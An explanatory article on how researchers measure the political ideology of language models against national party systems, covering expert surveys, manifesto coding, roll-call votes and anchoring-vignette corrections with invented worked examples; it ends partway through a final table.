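# Measuring the ideology of language models against national party systems

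## Party systems, ideological scales and what it means to place a language model

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers study their political leanings by asking them policy questions and comparing the answers with the positions of voters, politicians or parties. Most of this research concerns American models and American politics, as Miyazaki and Hall (2026) observe in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, and it usually measures models against the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Other countries have different parties, and often many more of them. Eleven competed on the proportional ballot in Japan's 2026 general election. Placing a model in a national party system means comparing its answers with the positions of that country's parties, so the same answers can produce a different result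 from the American one.

Suppose a user asks a model how a country should pay for health care, and it answers that the government should cover everyone and pay for it through taxes. In the United States, this answer falls on one side of a partisan divide. *Most Americans say government has a responsibility to ensure health care coverage* (Daniller, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,357 adults. In the survey, 52% of Democrats and Democratic leaners supported a single national programme run by the government, compared with 17% on the Republican side. More people in both groups, 90% and 41%, agreed with the broader position that the federal government must make sure everyone has coverage.

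In the United Kingdom, the same answer describes the existing National Health Service (NHS). The Health Foundation's *Mind the gap* (2025) reports a May 2025 poll of 2,286 people, 83% of whom thought the NHS should still be funded mainly through taxes. People intending to vote for Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, were less attached to the NHS's founding principles than other people, but still leaned towards keeping each one.

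Those figures describe voters, but parties can agree too. *Health Policy*, an account of the Danish system, describes a strong consensus among voters and parties behind tax-financed universal care, within a structure that has lasted almost half a century. In Canada's 2025 election, the Conservatives promised in their platform to protect universal public health care, as Global News (2025) reported, while the New Democrats, on the left, offered a new programme to cover services such as therapy. A test that scores support for tax-funded care as left-wing works tolerably well in the United States, but in Denmark it would put nearly every party on the left.

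Danish parties on the left and right do disagree about how far the public health system should use private providers. British opinion also divides by party when the question changes slightly. Taylor and Dayan, in *Public satisfaction with the NHS and social care in 2025 (BSA)*, found 81% support for tax funding in a survey from the autumn of 2025. But only 45% of Conservative and 30% of Reform supporters agreed that the NHS should "definitely" be available to everyone, compared with 68% of Labour supporters.

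### Party systems and the scales that describe them

A party system is the set of parties that compete in a country, together with the issues that divide them. In *Party Systems*, Chiaramonte (2026) emphasizes how parties behave towards one another and within the competition as a whole. Political scientists describe a party system by the number of parties, their shares of votes and seats, the ideological distance between them, and the underlying social cleavages, which are lasting divisions such as class or religion. In many countries, party systems have become less stable as voters switch parties more often and new parties break through, so placing a language model within a party system requires specifying a date as well as a country.

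An ideological scale is a numbered line with a description at each end. A party's placement is the number that marks where it stands on the scale, or a set of numbers when there are several scales. The examples here come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which political scientists place the parties of the country they study. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest wave, which covers 279 parties in 31 countries.

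The economic left-right scale places parties by the role they want government to play in the economy. The full question is in the codebook by Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues (2018), *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2017*. Parties on the left want government to play an active role, while those on the right want a smaller one, with privatisation, lower taxes, less public spending, lighter regulation and a leaner welfare state. Experts rate each party from 0 (extreme left) through 5 (centre) to 10 (extreme right), and the party's score is the mean of their ratings. The invented health care answer belongs towards the low end of this scale.

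A second scale, GAL-TAN, covers social and cultural questions. Its name comes from the initials of its two ends, green-alternative-libertarian and traditional-authoritarian-nationalist. The standard CHES question covers personal freedoms and democratic rights. Parties at 0 favour, for example, access to abortion, same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or greater democratic participation, while parties at 10 value order, tradition and stability and think government should be a firm moral authority. A party can be on the left economically and at the traditional end of GAL-TAN. Among radical right parties, Rovny and colleagues describe the French Rassemblement National as vaguely centre-left on economics and Spain's Vox as economically right-wing, a difference that a single left-right score would blur.

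GAL-TAN is the looser of the two scales. In *Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West*, Marks, Hooghe and colleagues (2006) treat both scales as summaries of parties' positions on the major issues, and they chose the composite name GAL-TAN because those issues vary. In some countries the scale mainly reflects disputes about the environment, in others a divide between religious and secular voters, and elsewhere immigration and the defence of the national community. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their question emphasises the libertarian and authoritarian elements over the green and nationalist ones. The 2017 survey included a second GAL-TAN question that named all the elements at both ends. Two studies can therefore both report a "GAL-TAN score" after asking experts rather different questions.

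### What a language model's answer is

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. To generate an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit what comes next. At this stage the model mostly continues text. Given one statement from a political questionnaire, it may well produce another, since statements usually follow one another in a questionnaire.

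Instruction training turns such a program into a chatbot. Developers continue the training on example requests, each paired with the kind of answer they want. Usually, people or another model then pick the better of two answers, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. This process affects the tone and length of answers, and whether the chatbot responds to a contested political question with a verdict, a survey of both sides, or a refusal. A political answer therefore reflects both the text used in the original training and the choices of developers and raters, but the answer alone does not show how much each contributed.

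"The model's ideology" is shorthand for a pattern in its outputs under stated conditions. When a voter agrees with a statement, the natural explanation is that she holds that view, which will probably also show in her vote and in arguments with friends. But a model that outputs "agree" can write a speech for the other side a minute later if asked. Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire whether anything inside the program deserves to be called a belief.

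The conditions include the model version, the language and wording of the question, the answer options, any standing instructions, and whether the model can search the web or generate reasoning before it answers. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) report theirs in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They gave each model the text of a parliamentary motion, told it to vote, and allowed only the words "for" and "against", plus "abstain" for Spain, where deputies have that option. They kept only the clauses of each motion that propose action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language that might sway the output. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero.

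At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should yield the same vote each time, but the vote does not show how close the probabilities were. If "for" has a probability of 0.51 and "against" 0.49, the recorded vote is "for" on every run, as it would be with 0.99 and 0.01. When the probabilities are that close, a trivial rewording of the prompt could reverse the vote.

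### Items, reference actors and scale

To place a language model ideologically, a researcher must choose the items it answers, the reference actors to compare it with, and the scale for measuring the distance between them.

Many researchers take their items from a voting advice application, a public questionnaire that voters use before elections to see which party's answers on policy statements are closest to their own. Political scientists also use these applications to locate the parties themselves, as Da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2021) do with a European application that covers more than 400 parties across three European Parliament elections. The statements are useful because they deal with concrete national issues, but there are few of them, typically between 20 and 65 according to Chen and colleagues, and somebody had to select them. Chen and colleagues instead used every parliamentary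 motion put to a vote within a set period, which gave 2,701 motions for the Netherlands alone. Researchers do not select the individual motions under this method, but the items still depend on what politicians decide to put to a vote.

The reference actors may be parties, individual legislators or voters, and the three may disagree. Even listing the parties takes some judgement. During the period that Chen and colleagues studied, the Dutch parties GroenLinks and the Labour Party merged, and a new party, NSC, was founded. The researchers recorded a neutral value wherever the merging parties had voted differently, and counted the earlier votes of NSC's founder as the party's own.

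The simplest measure is an agreement score, the share of items on which the model's answer matches a party's. It identifies the party nearest to the model without placing the model on the left or right. Doing so requires an ideological scale and a rule for turning answers into a position on it. Chen and colleagues report both agreement scores and coordinates on the two CHES scales.

### The same answers against different parties

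An invented example shows how much a model's placement depends on the reference actors. A researcher writes ten statements, each proposing a larger role for government in the economy. The model outputs "agree" for six and "disagree" for four. The score is the number of disagreements, from 0 (left) to 10 (right), so the model scores 4. Three countries have three parties each, and those parties answer the same ten statements. Each country's centre is its median party, the one with as many parties to its left as to its right.

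| Country | Scores of the parties | Median party | Model's distance from it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 9 | 7 | 3 points to the left | Left of every party |
| B | 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 0 | Centre |
| C | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 points to the right | Right of every party |

The model's answers, the statements and the scoring rule are the same in every row.

Even within a single country, a model's position relative to the centre can depend on how the centre is defined. Suppose parliament in country B has 100 seats, and the parties at 2, 4 and 8 hold 20, 25 and 55 of them. The median legislator belongs to the party at 8. The model, at 4, is level with the median party but four points to the left of the median legislator. Both descriptions are correct, so a report that a model is "left of centre" is incomplete without a definition of the centre.

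Measuring against the midpoint of the scale doesn't solve the problem either, because the midpoint depends on the statements in the test. A model that scores 4 out of 10 would count as slightly left in every country. But if the researcher replaces "The government should pay for hospitals" with "The government should own the supermarkets", the model's response to that item may change from "agree" to "disagree". If its score then rises to 5, it counts as centrist even though the model hasn't changed. The parties' scores would probably rise as well, which is a good reason to measure the model against parties.

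An ideological score and an agreement score can also conflict. Suppose the model's four disagreements are on statements 1 to 4, while a party disagrees with statements 7 to 10. Both score 4, so the distance between them is zero, yet their answers match only on statements 5 and 6, an agreement score of 20%. One number can stand in for ten answers only if a party's position on some statements is a good guide to its position on the rest.

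The problem of dimensionality is how many separate scales it takes to describe a country's parties without losing differences that matter. Anchoring means tying the numbers on a scale to something fixed, such as a description of a policy or of a fictional party that everyone places, so that a 4 from one judge means the same as a 4 from another. The CHES economic question labels 5 as the centre but attaches no policy to it, so experts in two countries could have different policies in mind. Cross-national validity is the wider requirement that equal scores stand for equal positions in different countries. This was an assumption in the invented example, where every party answered the same ten statements as if each meant the same thing everywhere. But a proposal to pay for health care out of taxes would be a large reform in the United States and existing policy in Denmark.

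## How parties are placed within one country

In the invented example, every party answered the same ten statements, but real parties seldom do this for researchers. Voting advice applications come closest, but most published party placements are based on expert judgement, the text of election programmes or votes in parliament. Each source has its own typical errors, and an error in a party's position also distorts the placement of any language model compared with it.

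### Expert surveys

The political scientists who answer CHES rate the position of a party's leadership, which may differ from that of its members or voters. *Measuring party positions in Europe* (Bakker, de Vries and colleagues, 2012) describes the 2010 wave, which included any party with at least 3% of the vote in the previous national election or a seat in the national or European parliament. Experts placed each party on the economic and GAL-TAN scales and rated its overall left-right ideology, its attitude to European integration, and its position on policies such as taxation and immigration. They separately rated how much each issue mattered to the party.

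Averaging the ratings can hide disagreement among experts. A party scores 5 if all ten experts rate it 5, but also if five rate it 2 and five rate it 8. CHES therefore also publishes the individual ratings, so users can calculate the disagreement themselves (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020, *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey*).

In 2010 the level of disagreement among experts varied widely between countries. Their ratings of a Portuguese party's economic position had an average standard deviation of 0.73 points, compared with 2.36 for an Irish party. Only eight Irish experts took part. If they were a random sample of everyone qualified to answer, the score of a typical Irish party would have a standard error of about 0.8 points (2.36 divided by the square root of 8). A half-point gap between that party and a language model would be smaller than this error, and so would be weak evidence that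 their positions differ.

Some of the disagreement among experts comes from the parties. Rovny and colleagues suggest that radical right parties may be deliberately ambiguous about economics. If so, adding more experts would not settle where those parties stand. Experts' ideological biases can also affect their ratings. De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, cite a finding that this was true of almost 16% of the experts in an earlier cross-national survey. Averaging the ratings removes such biases only if the experts lean in opposite directions.

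The main advantage of expert ratings is that experts can draw on everything they know about a party, including its manifesto, its campaign and its conduct in parliament. They can also rate a party in any year, even if it has no seats or manifesto. But nobody can say afterwards exactly what a score of 6.3 is based on. Anyone who uses the score has to assume that the experts judged the party's current policies, not the reputation it earned ten years earlier.

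The 2024 European wave collected answers from 609 political scientists between October and December. It covers every European Union country except Luxembourg, where too few experts replied, plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Outside Europe, CHES teams have surveyed experts on Australia, Canada, Israel, the United States and Latin America. The 2020 Latin American survey covers 112 parties and presidents in 12 countries, according to the University of Essex Library's *Chapel Hill Expert Survey (Latin America)*. De la Cerda and colleagues combined these surveys with the 2019 European wave to cover 434 parties in 48 countries. The combined data include no African countries, and they also omit Japan, South Korea and India.

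For those countries, researchers can use V-Party, a dataset on parties since 1970. For its first version, 665 experts rated 1,955 parties in 169 countries (Lührmann, Düpont and colleagues, 2020, *Varieties of party identity and organization (v-party) dataset V1*). They generally rated parties that had won more than 5% of the vote, a higher threshold than in CHES. At least four experts typically rate each party at each election, and the team combines their answers with a statistical model instead of a plain average. The Global Party Survey, by the political scientist Pippa Norris, used 1,861 experts to rate 1,043 parties in 163 countries, but it has run only once, so it can't show how a party's position has changed.

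### Election manifestos

The Manifesto Project analyses the programmes that parties publish before elections, which it treats as their main authoritative statements of policy. Its data go back to 1945. Trained coders split each manifesto into quasi-sentences, each containing a single statement. For example, "We will cut business taxes to encourage investment and recruit 5,000 police officers" is one sentence but two quasi-sentences. The coders then assign each quasi-sentence to one category from a fixed list, and the dataset gives the percentage of the manifesto in each category.

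Even with a common list, the same category can cover rather different things in different countries. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), some categories come in pairs, one for favourable mentions and one for unfavourable mentions. One pair covers special relationships with particular foreign countries, which means former colonies for British parties and the rest of Scandinavia for Swedish parties.

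To get from percentages to a position, most researchers use the project's left-right index, known as RILE. As Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011) explain, the calculation adds up 13 categories associated with the right and subtracts 13 associated with the left:

RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N

Here R and L are the numbers of quasi-sentences in the right and left categories, and N is the total number in the manifesto. The index runs from −100 (all left) to 100 (all right). The left categories include market regulation, welfare expansion and peace, while the right ones include free markets, a strong military, law and order, and traditional morality. RILE therefore mixes economic left-right with issues closer to GAL-TAN, so two parties can get the same score with quite different positions.

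An alternative is the log ratio, the natural logarithm of (R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5). Adding 0.5 keeps the formula usable when either count is zero. The two measures respond differently to the rest of the text, as three invented manifestos show.

| Manifesto | Left | Right | All quasi-sentences | RILE | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | −10 | −0.40 |
| Original plus 1,000 on the environment and culture | 300 | 200 | 2,000 | −5 | −0.40 |
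| Almost silent on left-right issues | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.34 |

Under RILE, the party moves halfway to the centre by adding pages on the environment and culture, although it has withdrawn none of its promises. Its log ratio does not change. But the log ratio gives the third party nearly the same position as the first based on five quasi-sentences, and coding a single sentence differently would shift that result noticeably.

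A deeper problem with both measures is that they count how much a party writes about an issue, which mixes emphasis with position. If two parties promise the same increase in pensions, one in a single sentence and the other in twenty, the second will come out further left even though their positions are identical. In Denmark, where the parties agree on tax-financed health care, the party that wrote most about expanding it would look the most left-wing on that issue.

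The project's founders chose to count emphasis. *Measuring the Ideology of Political Parties Worldwide* (Lavallée, Marx and colleagues, 2025) traces this choice to a theory that parties compete by stressing different issues, with each party endorsing only one side of an issue. If that were always true, emphasis would be a good guide to position. It works less well where parties openly disagree about the same question, as many now do about immigration.

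The category names can also mislead. Attia and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that "Economic Goals" is a residual category for general economic statements that fit nowhere else. A party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it because coders put the details in other categories. Coders also differ. *Manifestos and ideology* compares the project's coding of two Brazilian parties' manifestos with a separate coding under the same protocol and finds different left-right positions.

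Anyone who uses RILE must assume that emphasis reveals position and that another coder would have reached much the same result. Comparing a language model with a party adds a further mismatch, because a model asked whether the state should own the railways gives a position, whereas the party's score reflects how much space it gave to such topics. Coding a long text written by the model would be a fairer comparison, but the prompt would largely determine the text's topics.

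### Parliamentary votes

Where a parliament publishes how each member voted, in what is known as a roll call, researchers can estimate positions from the pattern of agreement alone. Nobody has to read the bills. A common model gives the probability that member i votes yes on bill j:

P(yes) = F(b_j × (x_i − c_j))

The member's position is x_i, and the cutting point c_j is the position at which a member would be equally likely to vote either way. The size of b_j describes how sharply the bill divides the two sides, and its sign determines which side tends to vote yes. F is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the values of x_i, b_j and c_j that make the recorded votes most probable. A party's position is then the mean or median of its members' positions.

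The formula doesn't refer to left or right, so the researcher has to look at who is at each end of the scale, and which bills divided them, before naming it. Bakker and colleagues see an advantage in expert surveys because the organisers choose the scales beforehand and ask about them directly.

In many parliaments the main line in the voting runs between government and opposition. Governing parties support the government's bills because their coalition depends on it, and opposition parties often vote against for quite different reasons. One may think a budget spends too little while another thinks it spends too much. In an invented parliament, the two centre parties govern together and the parties on either side of them oppose:

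| Votes | Left | Centre-left | Centre-right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 on government bills | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 on bills without a coalition line | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Left votes with Right 80 times out of 100, but with Centre-left only 20 times. A one-dimensional scaling of these votes will put Left and Right together at one end and the governing parties at the other. With a second dimension, the researcher could recover the left-right divide from the 20 votes on which Left and Right differ, if 20 are enough.

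Votes can also be misleading about where MPs stand within their own party. In January 2004 the British government's bill to raise university tuition fees passed by 316 votes to 311. Dozens of Labour MPs, many of them on the party's left, voted against it with the Conservatives. Judged by that vote alone, these rebels look like the most conservative Labour MPs.

Using a roll-call scale means assuming that votes express views on policy. This assumption is least reliable for governing parties, which may vote to keep a coalition agreement. A language model has no such agreement, so its vote on a motion may match a governing party's manifesto but contradict how that party voted. Vote-based measures also exist mainly for a small number of countries, which is why Lavallée and colleagues left them out of their worldwide dataset.

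### Answers to voting advice questionnaires

A voting advice application needs an answer from every party on every statement. In Germany, the Federal Agency for Civic Education, which runs the Wahl-O-Mat, asks the parties themselves to choose agree, disagree or neutral, and they can add a short justification. Elsewhere, researchers work out the answers from manifestos, speeches and press statements. The European application that Da Silva and colleagues studied used both methods. Parties placed themselves, researchers coded them independently, and the team compared the results and followed up on the differences.

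Parties know that voters will see these answers, so a party with an unpopular policy has a reason to soften its answer or choose "neutral", especially if nobody checks. Coding positions from documents makes it harder for parties to do this, but a small or new party may have published nothing on the question, and the researcher must then leave a gap or guess. With either method, "neutral" can mean a compromise, a split within the party or the lack of any policy.

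Researchers who use these answers must assume that the answers are sincere and that the selected statements cover what the country's parties really disagree about, but they can put the same statements to a language model and compare the answers one by one. Expert surveys don't allow this because no expert has rated the model, so researchers need another step to place it on the scale.

### How well the sources agree

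Experts and voters place parties in much the same way. Bakker and colleagues compared the 2010 CHES expert scores for overall left-right ideology with voters' placements from a 2009 European survey and with RILE, which is based on party manifestos. The expert scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the voters' placements but only 0.58 with RILE, which means RILE accounts for about a third of the variation in the expert scores. On European integration, the correlation was 0.75 with voters' placements and either 0.48 or 0.59 with manifestos, depending on how the researchers combined positive and negative mentions.

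The comparison puts the manifestos at a slight disadvantage because some dated from as early as 2000. It may also overstate the experts' accuracy, since they and the voters both know a party's reputation and could share the same outdated picture of it. A correlation also would not show whether one group had placed every party two points further right than the other. Finally, these figures pool parties from across Europe, and agreement is easier when the parties are as far apart as communists and the radical right. The order of two neighbouring parties in one country could still differ between sources.

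Lavallée and colleagues compared many more sources while building their own dataset, which merges 18 existing ones and covers 4,066 parties in 180 countries. They found that most sources put a party at nearly the same point. However, they had used expert ratings to weight the manifesto categories, so their manifesto scores aren't independent of the experts.

The sources can disagree about an individual party by more than the overall pattern suggests. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), the dataset scores the French Socialist Party in 1982 at 0.26 from an expert survey, 0.25 from Wikipedia's labels and 0.12 from the party's manifesto. The combined score is the average, 0.21. For years between surveys, the researchers drew a straight line from one score to the next. They also carried each source's first score back five years and its last score forward five years. This gives a number for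 almost any party and year, but a party that has changed course since the last survey will appear not to have moved.

Some researchers now ask language models to place the parties, which costs far less than surveying experts. Rovny and colleagues note that this work still relies on CHES to check the results. Attia and Chudziak cite earlier studies in which such placements agreed closely with expert surveys and least with manifesto coding. In their own test, they asked seven models about eight Japanese and South Korean parties. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, are older than today's best. When asked which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue, the models were right 58% of the time, while always naming the same party would have been right 22% of the time. When asked to rate a single party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the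 time, while always choosing the lowest level would have been right 38% of the time.

Using a model's own party placements to measure that model's ideology would be circular. If those placements are wrong, the error also affects the model's apparent distance from the parties.

### Where experts put the centre

A long-standing objection to expert surveys is that experts may centre the scale on their own country. De la Cerda and colleagues quote the political scientist Ian Budge, who wrote in 2000 that experts might all apply the same criteria for left and right, then added, "But they may not. We do not know." According to *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions (2018)*, the practical reason for doubt is that each CHES expert places the parties of just one country. Danish experts placed a fictional small-government party further right than experts elsewhere did, which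 is some evidence that the centre shifts. In one of the surveys that Lavallée and colleagues merged, experts were even told to place parties on the "national political spectrum".

If every Danish expert places every party two points too far right, the order of the parties and the gaps between them stay the same, so comparisons among Danish parties are little affected. Comparing a language model with those parties can be misleading if the model's score comes from a different source, because that score may not have the same shift.

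Suppose experts place three Danish parties at 3, 5 and 7, and a model scores 4 on an economic questionnaire that runs from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The model would be slightly left of the middle party only if a score meant the same on both scales. But the parties might score only 1, 2 and 3 on the questionnaire, because all of them accept a large welfare state. One point on the questionnaire would then correspond to two points on the experts' scale, and the model's 4 would become a 9, to the right of every party. This conversion assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the rightmost party, where there are no parties to check it against.

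## Putting parties from different countries on one scale

The three invented Danish parties had scores on both the experts' scale and the questionnaire, so scores on one could be converted to the other. Expert ratings from two countries have no parties in common, because experts rate only their own country's parties. In 2010, British experts placed the Labour Party at 4 on the economic scale from 0 to 10. Bakker, Jolly and colleagues, in *The European Common Space* (2014), wondered whether Swedish experts would have called the same party centre-right. Having more experts rate their own country's parties would not settle the question.

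Putting parties from different countries on one scale requires a bridge, meaning any item, party or description that people in more than one country have judged. American researchers had a similar problem because voters in different states had rated different Senate candidates. As Bakker, Jolly and Polk explain in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions* (2018), those voters had all rated President Obama and the two main parties as well, so researchers could use these ratings to link the states. Experts on European parties have no such politician in common. Some researchers have used the party groups of the European Parliament as a bridge, but Bakker and colleagues object that one group can contain national parties with quite different policies. They prefer fictional parties, which every expert can rate from the same description.

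| Who rates | Swedish parties | British parties | Fictional parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish experts | Yes | No | Yes |
| British experts | No | Yes | Yes |

### Differential item functioning and anchoring vignettes

Differential item functioning means people in different groups use the same scale differently, so equal scores do not mean equal positions. Bakker and colleagues illustrate it with a survey that Gary King and others ran in China and Mexico. The researchers asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with answers from "no say" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported considerably more say than Mexicans, although Freedom House rated China as not free and Mexico as partly free.

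King's team had also described several fictional people with different amounts of political influence, and asked everyone to rate them on the same scale. These descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, were the same in both countries, so the researchers attributed any difference in the ratings to how people used the scale. After they corrected for this, the result reversed, and Mexicans had more say than Chinese respondents.

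In the Chapel Hill surveys, the vignettes describe parties. De la Cerda and colleagues used three, which all experts rated on the economic scale:

- The left party wants the government to redistribute wealth, protect jobs and regulate business, and would fund social programmes through steeply progressive taxes.
- The centre party supports welfare policies within a market economy, and would spend on education and health to spread opportunity.
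- The right party wants small government, with minimal regulation of business and many state operations in private hands, and opposes high taxes.

The description of the middle party has changed over time. In the 2010 survey, the party valued a social safety net but preferred spending cuts to new taxes, which puts it to the right of the newer version. A change in its average rating between surveys would therefore not show that experts had changed how they use the scale.

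### Shift and stretch

The political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey published a method for correcting such ratings in 1977, for American voters who had rated presidential candidates. Later researchers adapted it to expert surveys. It treats each rating as a distorted report of a party's true position:

y_ij = a_i + b_i × X_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is expert i's rating of party j, X_j is the party's true position, and e_ij is random error. The other two terms describe the expert. The shift, a_i, is positive if the expert rates parties further right than they are and negative if the expert rates them further left. The stretch, b_i, is above 1 if the expert exaggerates the distances between parties and below 1 if the expert understates them. Leaving out the error and rearranging gives the correction:

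X_j = (y_ij − a_i) / b_i

The meaning of the signs varies between papers. Aldrich and McKelvey wrote the equation in the opposite direction, applying a and b to the rating to recover the true position. In their version, a positive shift means that someone rates parties too far left. The 2023 conference paper by de la Cerda and colleagues gives the equation in the form above, but its discussion of one figure interprets the signs as Aldrich and McKelvey did. The published article interprets the signs consistently with its equation, and this section follows that equation.

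Ratings of national parties alone cannot reveal an expert's shift, because for any number c:

a + bX = (a − bc) + b(X + c)

A researcher could move every Swedish party c points to the right, reduce the Swedish experts' shifts to match, and still predict the same ratings. Vignettes prevent this because they describe fictional parties whose true positions are the same for every expert, so moving one for the Swedes would also move it for the British. Two vignettes give two equations for an expert's two unknowns, and a third gives some protection against random error.

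The researcher still has to choose a zero, a unit and a direction for the common scale. De la Cerda and colleagues did this by confining the left vignette to a narrow band around −1.25 and the right vignette to one around 1.25. They also required every stretch to be positive, since a negative one would mean the expert had read the scale backwards. For the same reason, they excluded the eight experts, out of 735, who put the vignettes in the wrong order. They also excluded 53 who skipped the vignettes and eight who rated too few parties, which left 666.

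### Two parties with the same rating

Suppose the true positions of the left and right vignettes are 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. An expert in country A rates them 1 and 7, and an expert in country B rates them 2 and 10. Each expert also rates a party in their own country at 4, and none of the ratings contain random error. Subtracting 5 from every number puts zero in the middle of the scale, so the vignettes' true positions become −3 and 3.

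| | Expert in country A | Expert in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of left vignette, minus 5 | −4 | −3 |
| Rating of right vignette, minus 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Stretch | (2 + 4) / 6 = 1 | (5 + 3) / 6 = 1.33 |
| Shift | −4 + 3 × 1 = −1 | −3 + 3 × 1.33 = 1 |
| Rating of national party, minus 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Corrected position, minus 5 | (−1 + 1) / 1 = 0 | (−1 − 1) / 1.33 = −1.5 |
| Corrected position on the 0 to 10 scale | 5 | 3.5 |

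The correction preserves each party's place relative to the vignettes. The expert in country A put the national party halfway between them, so its corrected position is 5, halfway between 2 and 8. The expert in country B put the other party a quarter of the way from the left vignette to the right one, so its corrected position is 3.5. A language model with a corrected position of 4 would be to the left of country A's party and to the right of country B's, although it would seem to match both if compared with their raw ratings.

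### Filling the gaps

A table with all the experts as rows and all the parties as columns is mostly empty, because each expert rates only one country's parties. Aldrich and McKelvey's original method drops any respondent with a missing rating, so it would drop every expert. It also gives no margin of error for a party's position.

Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey scaling solves both problems. The researcher starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, broad enough that the data largely determine the result. Bakker, Jolly and Polk, for example, allowed any shift from −100 to 100. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of shifts, stretches and party positions, favouring those that make the observed ratings probable. A party's estimated position is the average of its draws, and their spread measures its uncertainty. Missing ratings add no evidence, so a party that few experts rated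 gets a wide margin of error. The researchers also let the size of the random error vary, because some experts are less consistent than others and some parties are harder to place.

### How much the correction changes

In Europe, experts' raw ratings are close to the positions corrected for differences in how experts use the scale. For the 2010 survey, Bakker and colleagues used a related scaling method that needed at least eight experts per party, which reduced the data to 118 parties in 14 countries. Almost 89% of experts placed the vignettes in the intended order, allowing for ties. Greek experts rated the centre-right and right-wing vignettes the same on average, so the researchers left Greece out. Within nearly every remaining country, the corrected and raw scores ranked the parties in much the same order, with rank correlations rarely below 0.90 and never below 0.81. In *Anchoring the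 Experts* (2014), Bakker, Edwards and colleagues compared the ratings of the 2010 vignettes directly and also found only limited differences between countries.

The 2014 survey had vignettes for three scales: economic left-right, socio-cultural and European integration. Bakker, Jolly and Polk estimated corrected positions for 249 parties from 337 experts' answers. The corrected positions correlated with the raw scores at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the scale. They had expected a worse result for the socio-cultural scale, whose content differs between countries, and suggest that disputes over immigration may have made it more uniform. They also repeated Marks and colleagues' analysis of party positions on European integration, and reached similar conclusions with raw and corrected scores.

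De la Cerda and colleagues then extended the comparison beyond Europe. In a 2023 conference paper covering 428 parties in 47 countries, they found a correlation of 0.98 on the economic scale. For the final version, published in *The Journal of Politics* in July 2026, they added Canada, made some modelling changes, and found a correlation of 0.992.

A correlation that high still allows differences between countries. In the published data, the parties' true positions have a standard deviation of 0.81. If each country's experts shifted all their parties by a fixed amount, and these shifts had a standard deviation of 0.1 across countries, the raw and true scores would still correlate at about 0.992 (0.81 divided by the square root of 0.81² + 0.1²). The parties range from −1.87 to 1.87, so 0.1 is about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Two countries with shifts in opposite directions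 could easily be half a point apart.

The estimated shift averaged −0.14 for North American experts, who rated parties too far left, and 0.09 for Latin American experts. If a North American and a Latin American party had the same raw score, the correction would place the North American party 0.23 further right, or about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among US parties, the correction moves the Democrats more than the Republicans, because American experts gave the left and centre vignettes unusually low ratings. Raw scores are therefore risky when researchers use American parties as a benchmark for other countries.

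Stretch also varied between countries. Israeli experts exaggerated the distances between parties, with an average stretch of 1.17, while Australian experts slightly understated them, at 0.95. The article's conclusion reverses these two countries, but its estimates match the worked figures in its main text.

The correction is small for a typical party. De la Cerda and colleagues put both sets of scores on a scale from 0, for the leftmost party, to 1, for the rightmost. The average party moved by 0.022, 95% moved by less than about 0.06, and the largest move was 0.099. Parties near the centre tended to move more, as did parties on which experts disagreed. The experts' own politics had little effect. Right-wing experts rated parties slightly further left than left-wing experts did, but the predicted difference between experts at the two extremes was only 0.15 on a scale from −1.87 to 1.87.

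The researchers used a version of the method that estimates each expert's shift and stretch separately instead of pulling them towards a common average. This makes large distortions easier to find, so the small ones they found are good evidence that experts rate the vignettes in similar ways. For comparisons within Europe, the raw economic scores seem adequate unless the result depends on a few tenths of a point. A comparison between a language model and parties on two continents should use the corrected scores.

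### Voters use the scale less consistently

Some studies compare language models with voters instead of parties, and voters use the scale differently from experts. *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures* (Lin and Lee, 2023) distinguishes three reasons why people in different countries might mean different things by the same position on a left-right scale. They may be thinking of a party or social group they belong to instead of policy, they may have different policies in mind, or they may agree about the policies but attach different numbers to them. Lin and Lee tested only for the third. They surveyed 18,051 people in nine European countries in early 2020, and described three fictional parties by their views on regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity.

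They measured the differences with a ratio that compares variation between countries with variation between vignettes:

R = (V_country + V_country-vignette) / (V_vignette + V_country + V_country-vignette)

Each V is a variance. V_vignette measures how far apart people place the three parties on average. V_country measures any tendency for people in one country to rate all the parties further right than people elsewhere, and V_country-vignette measures differences between countries in how people rate particular parties. If the average ratings were the same in every country, R would be 0. If R is close to 1, a respondent's country predicts the rating much better than the party being rated does.

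| Ratings | R |
|---|---|
| Experts' economic left-right, 2010 Chapel Hill survey | 0.011 |
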